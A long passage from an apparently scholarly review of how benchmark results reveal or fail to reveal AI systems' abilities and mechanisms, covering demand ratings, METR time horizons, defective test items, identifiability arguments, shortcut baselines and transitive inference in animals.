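The ratings also help explain why the same model can seem to reason well on one test and badly on another. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1 scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. GSM8K problems are at the low end of the reasoning scales, the easy olympiad problems are mostly around level 3, and the hard ones are more often at level 4. If the model's ability is close to these levels, its success curve would predict a large drop between the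 two halves.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same argument to the puzzles from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*. They find that larger puzzles mainly had more volume, while the reasoning demands stayed between about 2 and 4. They conclude that accuracy collapsed because of the length of the task, not a limit on reasoning, which agrees with the accumulated-error explanation. But volume is defined by the time a person needs, so it cannot show whether a model made occasional slips, lost track of the puzzle or stopped before finishing a long answer.

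### Do demand levels explain difficulty?

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict that the model fails and attribute the failure to the second ability, which is 2 when the item requires 4. This attribution is right only if the ratings identify what caused the failure, which takes more than predicting it.

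One reason for doubt is that much cruder ratings also predict fairly well. The supplement reports several simpler predictors:

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One rating by GPT-4o of how difficult the question is | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and the chance of guessing | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| All the ratings, each with a fixed weight | 0.80 | 0.71 |
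| All the ratings, in a random forest | 0.84 | 0.75 |

For the single difficulty rating, GPT-4o rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating did about as well as the language model trained on the text of the questions, and the full set of ratings added only 0.05. Much of what the 18 scales predict is therefore general difficulty, which doesn't show which particular ability a model lacks.

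The predictor with fixed weights resembles Fischer's model of human test items, in which each feature adds a set amount to an item's difficulty. The predictor did well on familiar tasks but barely beat the single rating on new benchmarks, so weights that suit one collection of benchmarks may not suit another.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the idea that a model passes when its abilities exceed the demands. For each scale, they calculated a probability using the Rasch model's formula, with the demand level as the item's difficulty. An ability of 4.3 gives 91% for a demand of 2 and 33% for a demand of 5. They then averaged the 18 probabilities and the chance of guessing correctly, giving low values extra weight. The AUROC of this average was 0.76, only slightly better than the single difficulty rating on familiar tasks. The random forest does much better, but it can use any pattern in the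 ratings, including patterns unrelated to abilities falling short of demands.

The ratings are also correlated with one another. On this battery, the scale for abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others, so items that rate high on abstraction usually rate high on those too. Embretson faced the same problem with Raven's matrices and solved it by writing new items that combined the features differently. A researcher could similarly add the necessary scientific facts to a GPQA question, which would lower its demand for knowledge and leave the reasoning much the same. If models then pass, they probably failed before because they lacked knowledge.

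### A language model as the rater

The results do not depend on using GPT-4o as both rater and test taker. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict, and it might have given high ratings to the items it was likely to get wrong. But when DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict, and the average AUROC on familiar tasks hardly changed. The average was 0.80 even with ratings from Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that agreed less well with people.

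Different language models may still make the same mistakes. According to the ratings, Apple's River Crossing puzzle requires understanding other minds, and Zhou and colleagues explain that the solver must work out which characters are compatible. But the rule about actors and agents only restricts who may be together. The puzzle would be the same with coloured counters, and solving it wouldn't require reasoning about beliefs. The rating seems to reflect the story more than the task. The monster versions of the Tower of Hanoi showed that a story can greatly change how difficult a problem is for people, but it doesn't change which abilities the solution logically requires.

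GPT-4o is also an old rater by the standards of late 2026. A stronger rater might assign better levels, but it could also change the scale, so a model's measured ability could rise or fall even if the model stayed the same.

### Human time as the difficulty variable

A much simpler approach measures difficulty with one variable, the time a task takes a person. METR uses this variable to define an AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's original dataset has 170 tasks, ranging from single steps on a computer to research engineering problems. METR estimated how long each task would take someone who knows the field but has not seen the task. It then fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length, and found that the time horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months.

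Timing people is slow and expensive because someone with the right expertise has to do every task. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates human time from the results of AI models. It uses an extension of the Rasch model that multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a number *a*, which is larger for tasks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If a model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 1, it succeeds 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 88% of the time when *a* is 2. Estimating abilities and difficulties together matters because the models did not all attempt the same tasks, and counting successes would make a task that only strong models had tried look too easy.

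The difficulties this calculation produces have no natural unit. Liu and colleagues compared them with METR's human times and found that each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26, so about five units separate a one-minute task from a one-hour task. A straight-line fit against difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

They then used this line to estimate times for tasks from other benchmarks. Cybench consists of computer security challenges and records how long the first human team took to solve each one. For 92.3% of the Cybench tasks in the analysis, the estimate was between half and twice the recorded time. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the times from task descriptions, they got the order roughly right but consistently overestimated the times.

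The relationship was weaker within Cybench, where the estimates accounted for 45% of the variation. METR's tasks vary enormously in length, and almost any sensible measure would rank a single click below a day of research. Tasks of similar length are harder to rank.

Liu and colleagues used the same line to estimate that the best models of 2025 had a time horizon of about two hours and that the horizon doubled roughly every six months. The two-hour figure is out of date, because leading models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The growth rate is similar to METR's, which gives some support to METR's finding, but the two estimates are not independent because Liu and colleagues used METR's tasks and human times to set their scale.

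The time a task takes humans is a good predictor of its difficulty for AI agents, but it reveals little about why the task is difficult. Longer tasks usually have more steps, more opportunities for error and more to search through, and they may need rarer knowledge. Any of these could cause agents to fail. Ord's half-life model attributes the decline in agents' success on longer tasks to a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, but human time would still predict failure if longer tasks were hard for another reason.

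### What human time leaves out

Some tasks are much easier or harder for AI agents than the time they take humans would suggest. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Agents may do best on tasks that resemble their training, that let them check their progress easily, or that require no new ideas.

A 2026 analysis tested such explanations on METR's software and research tasks. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment with the tools an agent would have and graded the task on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no. The analysis then compared these grades with how much better or worse four recent models had done than their time-horizon curves predicted. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

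The three features chosen in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Across the wider list, only one feature was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent could solve the task just by combining approaches it already knew.

The result is only weak evidence that these features don't matter. By 2026 METR had expanded its set to 228 tasks, but that is still only about 1.4% of the size of Zhou and colleagues' battery, so chance variation could easily hide a real effect. All the tasks are scored automatically and most involve software, so they may vary too little to show what difference a feature makes. Errors in the human times would also hide effects, because the analysis treats those errors as differences between people and AI. Still, the result shows that nobody should assume an obvious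 feature, such as how easy the work is to check, explains agents' uneven performance on these tasks.

### Hard items and defective items

An item can have a low success rate because it is hard or because its scoring is wrong. If the answer key contains an error, a model that solves the problem still fails the item. Statistical methods that infer difficulty from results treat such an item as extremely hard. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because their method cannot give a reliable difficulty for them. The results alone cannot show whether an unsolved task is very hard or impossible.

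This problem can be common even in a benchmark that people have checked, such as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark contains 500 real issues from software projects. A model writes a change to the program, and automatic tests decide whether the change resolves the issue. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the issues during training.

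Together, these two faults can make a pass misleading. Suppose a test requires a particular function name that the problem statement never mentions. A model will probably fail this test even if it solves the problem properly. It can pass if it remembers the original solution from its training data, so a pass is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

Defects can also make a task property, such as length, look like a source of difficulty when it isn't. If a system solves every task correctly, but faulty tests reject 5% of its solutions to 15-minute tasks and 30% of its solutions to four-hour tasks, it will score 95% and 70%. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that the system struggles with longer tasks. Longer tasks plausibly do have more faulty tests, since there are more details to get wrong when writing the tests.

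The remedy is to inspect the items. Researchers did this in September 2026 for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, and separated the hard tasks from the defective ones. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for incorrect answers and ambiguous questions in their battery, but they acknowledge that imperfect grading still limits how well any predictor can do.

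### Items that people find easy

Demand levels and human time are both based on what people find difficult, so they will mislead wherever different things are difficult for AI models. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) looks for such cases with items that are easy for people. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four variants of an item right.

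This drop is slightly larger than it would be if a model's failures were independent. In that case, a model with a 97% chance of passing each variant would pass all four 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time, and the actual average is slightly lower. If a model always failed the same few items, it would score nearly the same on both measures. The models must therefore often fail one variant of an item and pass another, so a single pass on an easy item does not show that a model can solve that kind of item reliably.

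Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. By the rule of thumb behind the demand levels, an item that nearly everyone can solve belongs at level 1 or below, and a person would usually solve it quickly. Neither demand level nor human solving time would therefore mark these items as likely failures. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics could not identify them anyway, because they apply only to text and have no scale for vision.

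## Formal arguments about what a pass can identify

Most of the studies so far examine which items a system fails. The items it passes can leave its mechanism undetermined in two ways. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses a computer that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. It returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged, so it seems to repeat its input, but for 6 it returns 126. One rule that fits all six results is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*, because the product is zero for the first five numbers.

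Testing the number 6 rules out simple repetition. But the computer might add 2*n* − *n* at the end instead of *n*. It would then take different steps but return the same number for every input, so no further input could reveal the difference. Similarly, a benchmark may lack the items on which two mechanisms give different answers, or no such items may exist.

### Anderson's mimicry result

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what people hold in mind when they picture something. Some thought it was a picture-like code, such as a grid of light and dark points. Others thought it was a set of propositions, abstract statements such as "this line meets that one at a right angle". Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not show which view was right.

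Anderson divided a theory of the mind into a representation and the processes that use it. These processes encode what a person sees into an internal state, transform one internal state into another, and decode an internal state into a response. A theorist can't predict anything from a representation without the processes, so a theorist can change the representation and keep the same predictions by choosing different processes.

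Suppose a model transforms its internal states by a process *T*, and a rival model uses another code. Let *f* translate each state of the first model into the rival's code. Anderson requires that *f* never give two states the same translation and that a computer could carry it out in both directions. The rival encodes whatever it sees as the translation of the first model's state. To transform a state *x*, it translates *x* back, applies *T* and translates the result into its own code:

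*T*\*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))).

To respond, the rival translates its state back and applies the first model's decoding. At every step, the rival's state is the translation of the first model's state, so the two always give the same response.

A device that stores numbers in binary could make the same kind of errors as the first section's column-addition device. To add 67 and 58, the binary device would convert both numbers to decimal, add them column by column and convert the sum back to binary. If both devices tend to make mistakes when they carry, both will get 67 + 58 wrong more often than 42 + 31, so you cannot tell from their errors how they store numbers.

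Anderson's example is an experiment in which Cooper and Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, people turn a grid of points in small steps until the letter is upright, then compare it with a stored letter. Anderson's propositional model lists the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the letter's tilt. It also changes the tilt in small steps, but it only has to change the angles that give the tilt, so it does not have to translate the list back into a picture. Both models need more steps for letters that are further from upright, so both predict slower responses to those letters.

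### Hayes-Roth's reply, response times and simplicity

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth rejected the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories, and denied that a propositional model is as credible as a picture model just because it can account for the same data. Hayes-Roth also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Anderson answered in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

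The objection about translation limits the theorem to codes that preserve the same information. Anderson had stated this condition and thought that pictures and propositions met it. Behaviour can distinguish two codes when one loses information that the other keeps. For example, a device that rounds every number to the nearest ten before storing it cannot mimic column addition, because it stores 42 and 44 as the same number.

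Response times are a further constraint. The binary device converts, adds and converts back, while the decimal device only adds. If addition takes 20 milliseconds and each conversion takes 5, the binary device needs 30 milliseconds and the decimal device 20. Anderson answered that the rival device's basic operations might be faster. He accepted that knowledge of the brain could rule this out, but said that psychologists did not have that knowledge. Mimicking response times therefore depends on a testable assumption about speed.

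Under Buller's stricter condition, a longer response time indicates more steps only if the same kind of physical process always carries out a given kind of step. Otherwise, a procedure with fewer steps could take longer. Response time is even less informative for a transformer that answers without reasoning tokens, because the model uses the same number of layers for easy and hard sums. The number of reasoning tokens is a closer equivalent to human response time, and McCoy and colleagues found that it could reveal an effect that did not show up in accuracy.

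Simplicity is a weaker guide. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which Sternberg showed people up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. People took longer when the list was longer, which suggests that they searched it digit by digit. The digit's position in the list made no difference to their times, so they seem to have searched the whole list every time. Stopping at the digit would have been more efficient, so anyone who assumed that people used the most efficient procedure would have chosen the wrong one.

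Anderson found that such criteria can also conflict. A single code for words and pictures would be simpler, since one set of laws would cover both. But well-designed computer languages use separate formats for different kinds of information to speed up processing, which suggests that the mind has several codes.

The part of Anderson's argument that still holds is that behaviour tests a representation and its processes together. A wrong prediction counts against the combination and every model that mimics it, while a correct one supports them all equally. This matters much more to someone who wants to know how a system works than to someone who wants to forecast its scores, because perfect mimics will also give the same answers to new items.

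### When observations identify a property

Forecasts go wrong when two mechanisms agree on the items in a benchmark but differ on others. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding this. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies, each a rule that fixes the answer to every item, and a property that some of the policies have and others lack. A set of observations identifies the property if the observations always determine whether the observed policy has it.

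Their theorem is that a set of observations identifies a property exactly when any two policies that differ in the property also differ in at least one of the observations. The proof has two parts:

- Suppose two policies differ in the property but produce the same observations. Any method that relies only on the observations must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them.
- Suppose there is no such pair. Then all the policies that produce a given set of observations agree on the property. One can find a policy on the list that matches the observations and report whether it has the property, and the report will always be right.

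Suppose the list contains only two policies, column addition and a table of two-digit sums. Both give correct answers to all 10,000 two-digit sums, so passing them does not identify the ability to add three-digit numbers. A correct answer to 342 + 131 does, because the table does not contain that sum. Repeating the two-digit sums would reduce the effect of random errors but would not distinguish the policies.

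Luo and colleagues applied the theorem to small logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". Suppose a problem states that Rex is a dog and that if Rex is a dog, Rex barks. The correct answer for the statement "Rex barks" is "true". Replacing the fact that Rex is a dog with the fact that Rex is brown changes the answer to "unknown". Adding to the original problem that Tom is tall leaves the answer the same. A system has the property of interest if it answers the original correctly, changes its answer when it should and keeps it when it should.

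They compared seven policies. The ideal policy has the property and the other six lack it:

- One repeats its original answer after every edit.
- One changes its answer after every edit, including edits that make no difference.
- One always chooses the same letter in a multiple-choice question.
- One responds properly only when certain letters stand for certain answers.
- Two respond properly when the researcher collects the answer in one way but not in another.

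Each problem has three versions: the original, one with a changed answer and one with a harmless edit. There are six ways to assign the letters A, B and C to the three answers. A researcher can either let the model write a letter or compare the probabilities it gives to the three letters. This makes 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 observations per problem.

| Observations | Number | Groups of policies they separate | Policies they confuse with the ideal one |
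|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Add the version with a changed answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Add the version with a harmless edit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Add the other way of collecting answers | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Add the other letter assignments | 36 | 7 | 0 |

All seven policies look the same on the original question alone, while the full set of 36 observations separates all seven. The choice of observations matters more than their number. Without the version that has a changed answer, the remaining 24 observations cannot distinguish three of the policies from the ideal one. Yet two observations are enough to identify the property if one is a written answer to the version with a changed answer, the other is a probability comparison for the version with a harmless edit, and both use suitable letter assignments. Luo and colleagues found 26 such pairs. Each pair separates the ideal policy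 from the other six, though it may not separate those six from one another.

These results hold only for the seven policies on the list. An eighth policy that responded perfectly to short problems like these but failed on longer ones would match the ideal policy on all 36 observations, so the observations could not identify success on longer problems. Anderson's result is an extreme case, where the list contains two systems that give the same answers to every possible item. The property in this example concerns only behaviour, so identifying it does not show what mechanism produces the answers.

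### Accuracy and response to changes

Luo and colleagues also tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The main comparison used 48 sets of problems covering all six possible changes of answer. The models answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly but responded correctly to both kinds of edit in only 32.4% of cases.

Part of this gap arises because the stricter measure requires correct answers to all three versions. A model that got each version right 62% of the time, independently, would get all three right 24% of the time. The gap alone therefore does not show that the models ignored the changes.

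An earlier pilot gives more direct evidence. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they kept their answer after 91.8% of the edits that left the correct answer unchanged, but gave the new correct answer after only 16.8% of the edits that changed it. They may have tended to stick with their first answer, or they may have rarely chosen "unknown", which was always the new correct answer. The two kinds of edit also differed in length and wording, which could have affected the responses. The models are also too small and old to tell us much about the leading systems of late 2026.

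### Simple solvers as existence proofs

A researcher can also show that a benchmark doesn't require an ability by building a system that lacks the ability and still passes. The classic case is natural language inference, where each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the solver must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, several groups trained models on the hypotheses alone. These models did far better than chance, even though the task makes no sense without the premise.

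They could do so because of how people had written the items. For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs, workers read a picture caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. Someone who has to write a false sentence may use a word such as "nobody", and a model can learn to associate that word with contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one RoBERTa language model on the hypotheses alone, which scored 70% on SNLI, and another on both sentences, which scored 91%.

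In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built an image classifier that examined small patches of a photograph separately and added up the evidence, ignoring how the patches fitted together. It did well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so a good score there did not require recognizing an object's overall shape.

If a system without an ability reaches a score, that score does not require the ability. This argument is valid but limited. The hypothesis-only model's result establishes this for a score of 70% on SNLI but not for 91%, and it does not show how other systems reach their scores. For example, a lookup table can pass a test of two-digit addition, but this is no reason to think that a child who passes has memorized 10,000 sums.

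Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether the model that saw both sentences was using the premise. They chose items that a hypothesis-only model, or a model that ignored word order, had answered correctly. They then edited each premise to change the correct answer, but kept the hypothesis the same. In one item, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl was walking the ox in a green field, so the answer was "contradiction". In the edited premise, she sits on an ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

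A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before the edit and be wrong. RoBERTa, given both sentences, scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of change. It scored 42% on the sixth, where the original premise left open whether the hypothesis was true and the edited premise implied it. A simple model that saw both sentences but took little account of word order scored 16% on the edited SNLI items, so the edits had not introduced obvious new clues. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise much of the time, even though its training data would have let it do fairly well with the hypothesis alone.

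*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more models and tasks, and reports that models trained on the full input may still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data. Srikanth and Rudinger cite earlier work showing that a dataset can contain other shortcuts even when models do badly with part of the input, so failing to find a simple solver does not rule them out.

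A recent dispute about human-like AI involves a similar argument. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of these experiments, a two-stage choice game with rewards. Without training on the task, these models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

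A comparable match on this task therefore doesn't require training on human decisions. Centaur's match is also weak evidence that it works as people do, since its developers trained it to reproduce human choices. But the other systems are language models too, and nobody has shown that they lack whatever mechanism people use, so the comparison is a less decisive existence proof than a model that never sees the premise.

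### Weighing a pass as evidence

Researchers rarely have a complete list of possible mechanisms, or an item that rules one out with certainty. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, treats the question as one of probability. Researchers start with a probability for each hypothesis about how a system works. An observation then raises the probability of the hypotheses under which it was more likely. For two hypotheses, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

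Suppose we think a system is equally likely to use column addition or a table of two-digit sums. Either method would pass a two-digit test with probability 0.99, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the probability of column addition at 50%. Now suppose the system gets a three-digit sum right. If column addition would do this with probability 0.95 and the table with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the probability of column addition rises to 95%.

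For a person, we might start out 99% confident that they haven't memorized the answers, because hardly anyone memorizes 10,000 sums. Passing the two-digit test would leave us at 99%, so our confidence comes from what we already know about people, not from the pass.

The Bayesian account applies this reasoning to language models and concludes that behaviour is weaker evidence about their mechanisms than about people's. Decades of research have narrowed down the strategies people are likely to use, but researchers know less about the strategies models learn, or about how question format, tokenization and training data affect their answers.

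A failure illustrates the second problem. Suppose a test-taker is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and fails 90% of the time without it. With the ability, it fails 5% of the time if the format causes no trouble and 80% of the time if it does. If the format has a 5% chance of causing trouble, a failure lowers the probability that the test-taker has the ability from 50% to 9%. If that chance is 50%, the probability falls only to 32%, so the same failure is much weaker evidence when we understand the test-taker less well.

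This difference between people and models depends on current knowledge, so it should shrink as researchers learn more about models. Even now, behavioural evidence can be strong. The three-digit sum multiplied the odds by 19, and a well-chosen diagnostic item can do the same for a language model. The account recommends studying a model's internal computation, which gives more direct evidence about mechanism. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* finds that evidence from interventions on models' internal processes is still scarce.

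### Two errors in judging models

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against two ways of underestimating a model. One is to blame a failure on a missing ability when something else, such as an auxiliary demand, caused it. In one experiment they cite, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

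Deciding which demands are auxiliary can be hard. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve letter puzzles at least as well as the average person. In one puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without tools.

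If counting is not part of reasoning by analogy, the failures are weak evidence about that ability. But someone could excuse almost any failure by naming another demand of the task afterwards. A fair test would remove the proposed obstacle, for instance by numbering the letters, and check whether performance recovers.

The pilot by Luo and colleagues shows why this check matters. Only 46% of the models' answers were valid when they had to write a letter, compared with 99% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters instead. The models responded correctly to both kinds of edit in 9 of 288 cases with written answers and 23 of 288 with probabilities. Writing a valid answer was an obstacle, but most of the failures remained after the researchers removed it.

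A test that limits a model's computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf tried an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They had it fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after few repetitions but "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

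The other error is to deny that a model has an ability because its mechanism differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method. They accept that human abilities are a natural place to start, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, but they deny that a model must process information as people do to have an ability.

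Da Pelo and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring some similarity of structure as well as behaviour before they call an AI system a plausible model of cognition. This standard is appropriate for claims about how people think, since a system that works differently may explain little about human thinking, but it is less useful for predicting what a system can do. For example, a device that adds in binary is a poor model of a child doing sums on paper, but it will get three-digit sums right.

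## Behavioural experiments that separate mechanisms

Diagnostic items can separate two mechanisms that both pass a test. Researchers have used them most thoroughly to study transitive inference, which means working out that A beats C from "A beats B" and "B beats C".

Piaget believed that children could not make transitive inferences until they were about seven. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children understood the logic but forgot the premises. They also saw that three items allow a shortcut similar to the one in Jiang and Zhai's questions about people in a line. If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, a child can choose Alice over Carol just because Alice is never the shorter one.

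Bryant and Trabasso used five rods, A to E, and trained children thoroughly on the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE. The critical test is B against D, because the children have never compared these two and each has been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter in another. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, notes that a series of four would not be enough, because D would then appear in only one trained pair, which would identify it as an end of the series. Early work suggested that four-year-olds could make the inference, but studies that ruled out shortcuts put the typical age at about five.

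### Animals that pass

Animals can take the same test without language. An experimenter gives food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offers B and D together. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* (Giurfa, Lee and Macri, 2025) lists fish, pigeons, crows and their relatives, rats, monkeys and chimpanzees among the animals that choose B. Paper wasps also choose B after learning to avoid colours paired with electric shocks.

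Giurfa and colleagues trained 211 honey bees on five odours. In each pair, one odour came just before a drop of sugar water and the other just after it. This procedure fixes how often a bee experiences each odour with and without a reward, whereas a free-flying bee can avoid the unrewarded options. The bees learned the pairs but responded equally to odours B and D, whatever the order of training. Their responses depended mainly on how often each odour had preceded sugar and on what they had learned most recently.

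A simple tally of rewards predicts the bees' result, since B and D have the same record. An animal that prefers B must be using more than a tally, but it need not be reasoning. Allen's *Transitive inference in animals* describes an alternative called value transfer, which von Fersen and colleagues proposed in 1991. B appears alongside A, which always earns a reward, so some of A's value may transfer to B, whereas D is never paired with a stimulus that is always rewarded.

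Zentall tested value transfer on pigeons with two pairs. The pigeons were always rewarded for choosing A over B, rewarded half the time for choosing C over D, and never rewarded for choosing B or D. Nothing in this training implies that B ranks above D, yet the pigeons tended to choose B over D. Value transfer is therefore a real effect, and it could explain a preference for B in the five-item test.

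This explanation is harder to defend with a series of seven items, because the test pair can then be C and E, whose neighbours have all been rewarded equally often. A defender of value transfer could reply that B gains value from A and passes some of it to C. Allen points out that defenders can repeat this reply until it becomes implausible, but that people will disagree about when that happens.

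### Are the animals reasoning?

Another kind of experiment gives a low-ranking item a high rate of reward. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) began with a block of trials that contained only F and G, the last two pictures in a list of seven. Choosing F was always rewarded, so an animal that relied on past rewards should have kept choosing F when higher-ranking pictures appeared. But the extra training did not disrupt the monkeys' learning of the list. After many sessions, the monkeys even learned to expect that new pictures would rank above F. People new to the task favoured F at first but quickly stopped.

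Monkeys can also use an order they learned in one task when doing another. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* (Jensen, Altschul and colleagues, 2013), monkeys learned some lists by touching all the pictures on a screen in the right order and others by choosing between pairs. When they switched tasks, their knowledge of the list helped from the start. Habits tied to particular pairs would not explain this.

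These results suggest that monkeys store something like a position for each item. In *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) built an algorithm that estimates each item's position on a line, with some uncertainty, and updates all the estimates after every trial, including those for items not on the screen. The paper reports that models based on reward prediction routinely fail at transitive inference. But Allen describes a simple neural network, built by De Lillo and colleagues, that chose B over D after ordinary training by error correction. "Associative learning" covers many procedures, so the failure of some does not show that all of them fail.

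Researchers often treat the associative explanation as the default, which anyone who credits an animal with reasoning must first refute. *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, an encyclopedia entry, discusses the objection that a statistical null hypothesis has special status because of how significance tests work, whereas an ordinary rival explanation needs its own support, such as better predictions. By that standard, the experiment with F and G is evidence for stored positions and against a reward tally, but it does not show that monkeys apply a rule of logic.

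Phillips is also cautious because animals usually learn one order through many rewarded trials, whereas adults can hear a new set of premises once and draw the conclusion. The rewards also need not imply an order, since preferences can run in a circle. Phillips argues that an animal would show the human kind of inference if it succeeded on the first presentation of each new series.

Some animals learn quickly in more natural settings. In an experiment that Allen describes, hens watched a single fight between a stranger and a bird that already dominated them. The hens never attacked a stranger that had won, but they often attacked and beat one that had lost. This could be an inference from one observation, but hens that simply avoided winners and attacked losers would behave the same way. The experiment has only three ranks, so it allows the kind of shortcut that Bryant and Trabasso used five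 rods to prevent.

### Positions and chains

The dispute is easier to test if we compare two specific procedures. One stores a position for each item and answers a question by comparing two positions. The other stores or reads the premises and links them, inferring from "B beats C" and "C beats D" that B beats D. Both answer every question correctly if they work without error.

Suppose neighbouring items are one unit apart on the line, and each remembered position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two remembered positions then has a standard deviation of √2. For items *d* places apart, the probability of ordering them correctly is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

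For the chain, suppose each premise holds independently with probability 0.95 and the system guesses if any premise fails. It completes a chain of *d* premises with probability 0.95ᵈ and guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases. Its success rate is therefore 0.95ᵈ + ½(1 − 0.95ᵈ).

| Places apart | Comparing positions | Chaining premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 92% | 95% |
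| 3 | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

A distance effect is a change in accuracy that depends on how far apart two items are in a learned order. Comparing positions makes distant pairs easier, because noise rarely reverses positions that are far apart. Distant pairs are harder with chaining, since each extra premise adds a chance of error.

The scores for each distance distinguish the two mechanisms, but an overall score would hide this difference. A series of seven items has 15 pairs that are not neighbours. On these pairs, comparing positions would average 97% and chaining 92%, so both would pass a test with a 90% threshold.

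The items at the ends can distort the comparison because they allow a shortcut. In a series of seven items from A to G, only two of the six neighbouring pairs include A or G, but all the pairs five or six places apart do. A system that knew only the two ends would therefore seem to do better on pairs that are further apart. To prevent this, experimenters can add an extra item at each end and never ask about either.

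### Why simple training produces a line

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) uses a simple model of neural network learning to explain how a learner can arrange items in a line after learning only about neighbours. The model fits the training answers while keeping its weights small.

Suppose first that the model has one adjustable number for each item, its rank, and that its answer to a pair is the first item's rank minus the second's. A positive answer means the first item wins. Training sets the target answer to +1 for A against B, B against C, C against D and D against E. The ranks 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 satisfy all four. The answer to B against D is then 1 − (−1) = 2, which is correct and twice as strong as the answers the model learned. Pairs further apart get even stronger answers, so noise is less likely to reverse them.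 The model can therefore make the inference and show a distance effect without combining two premises.

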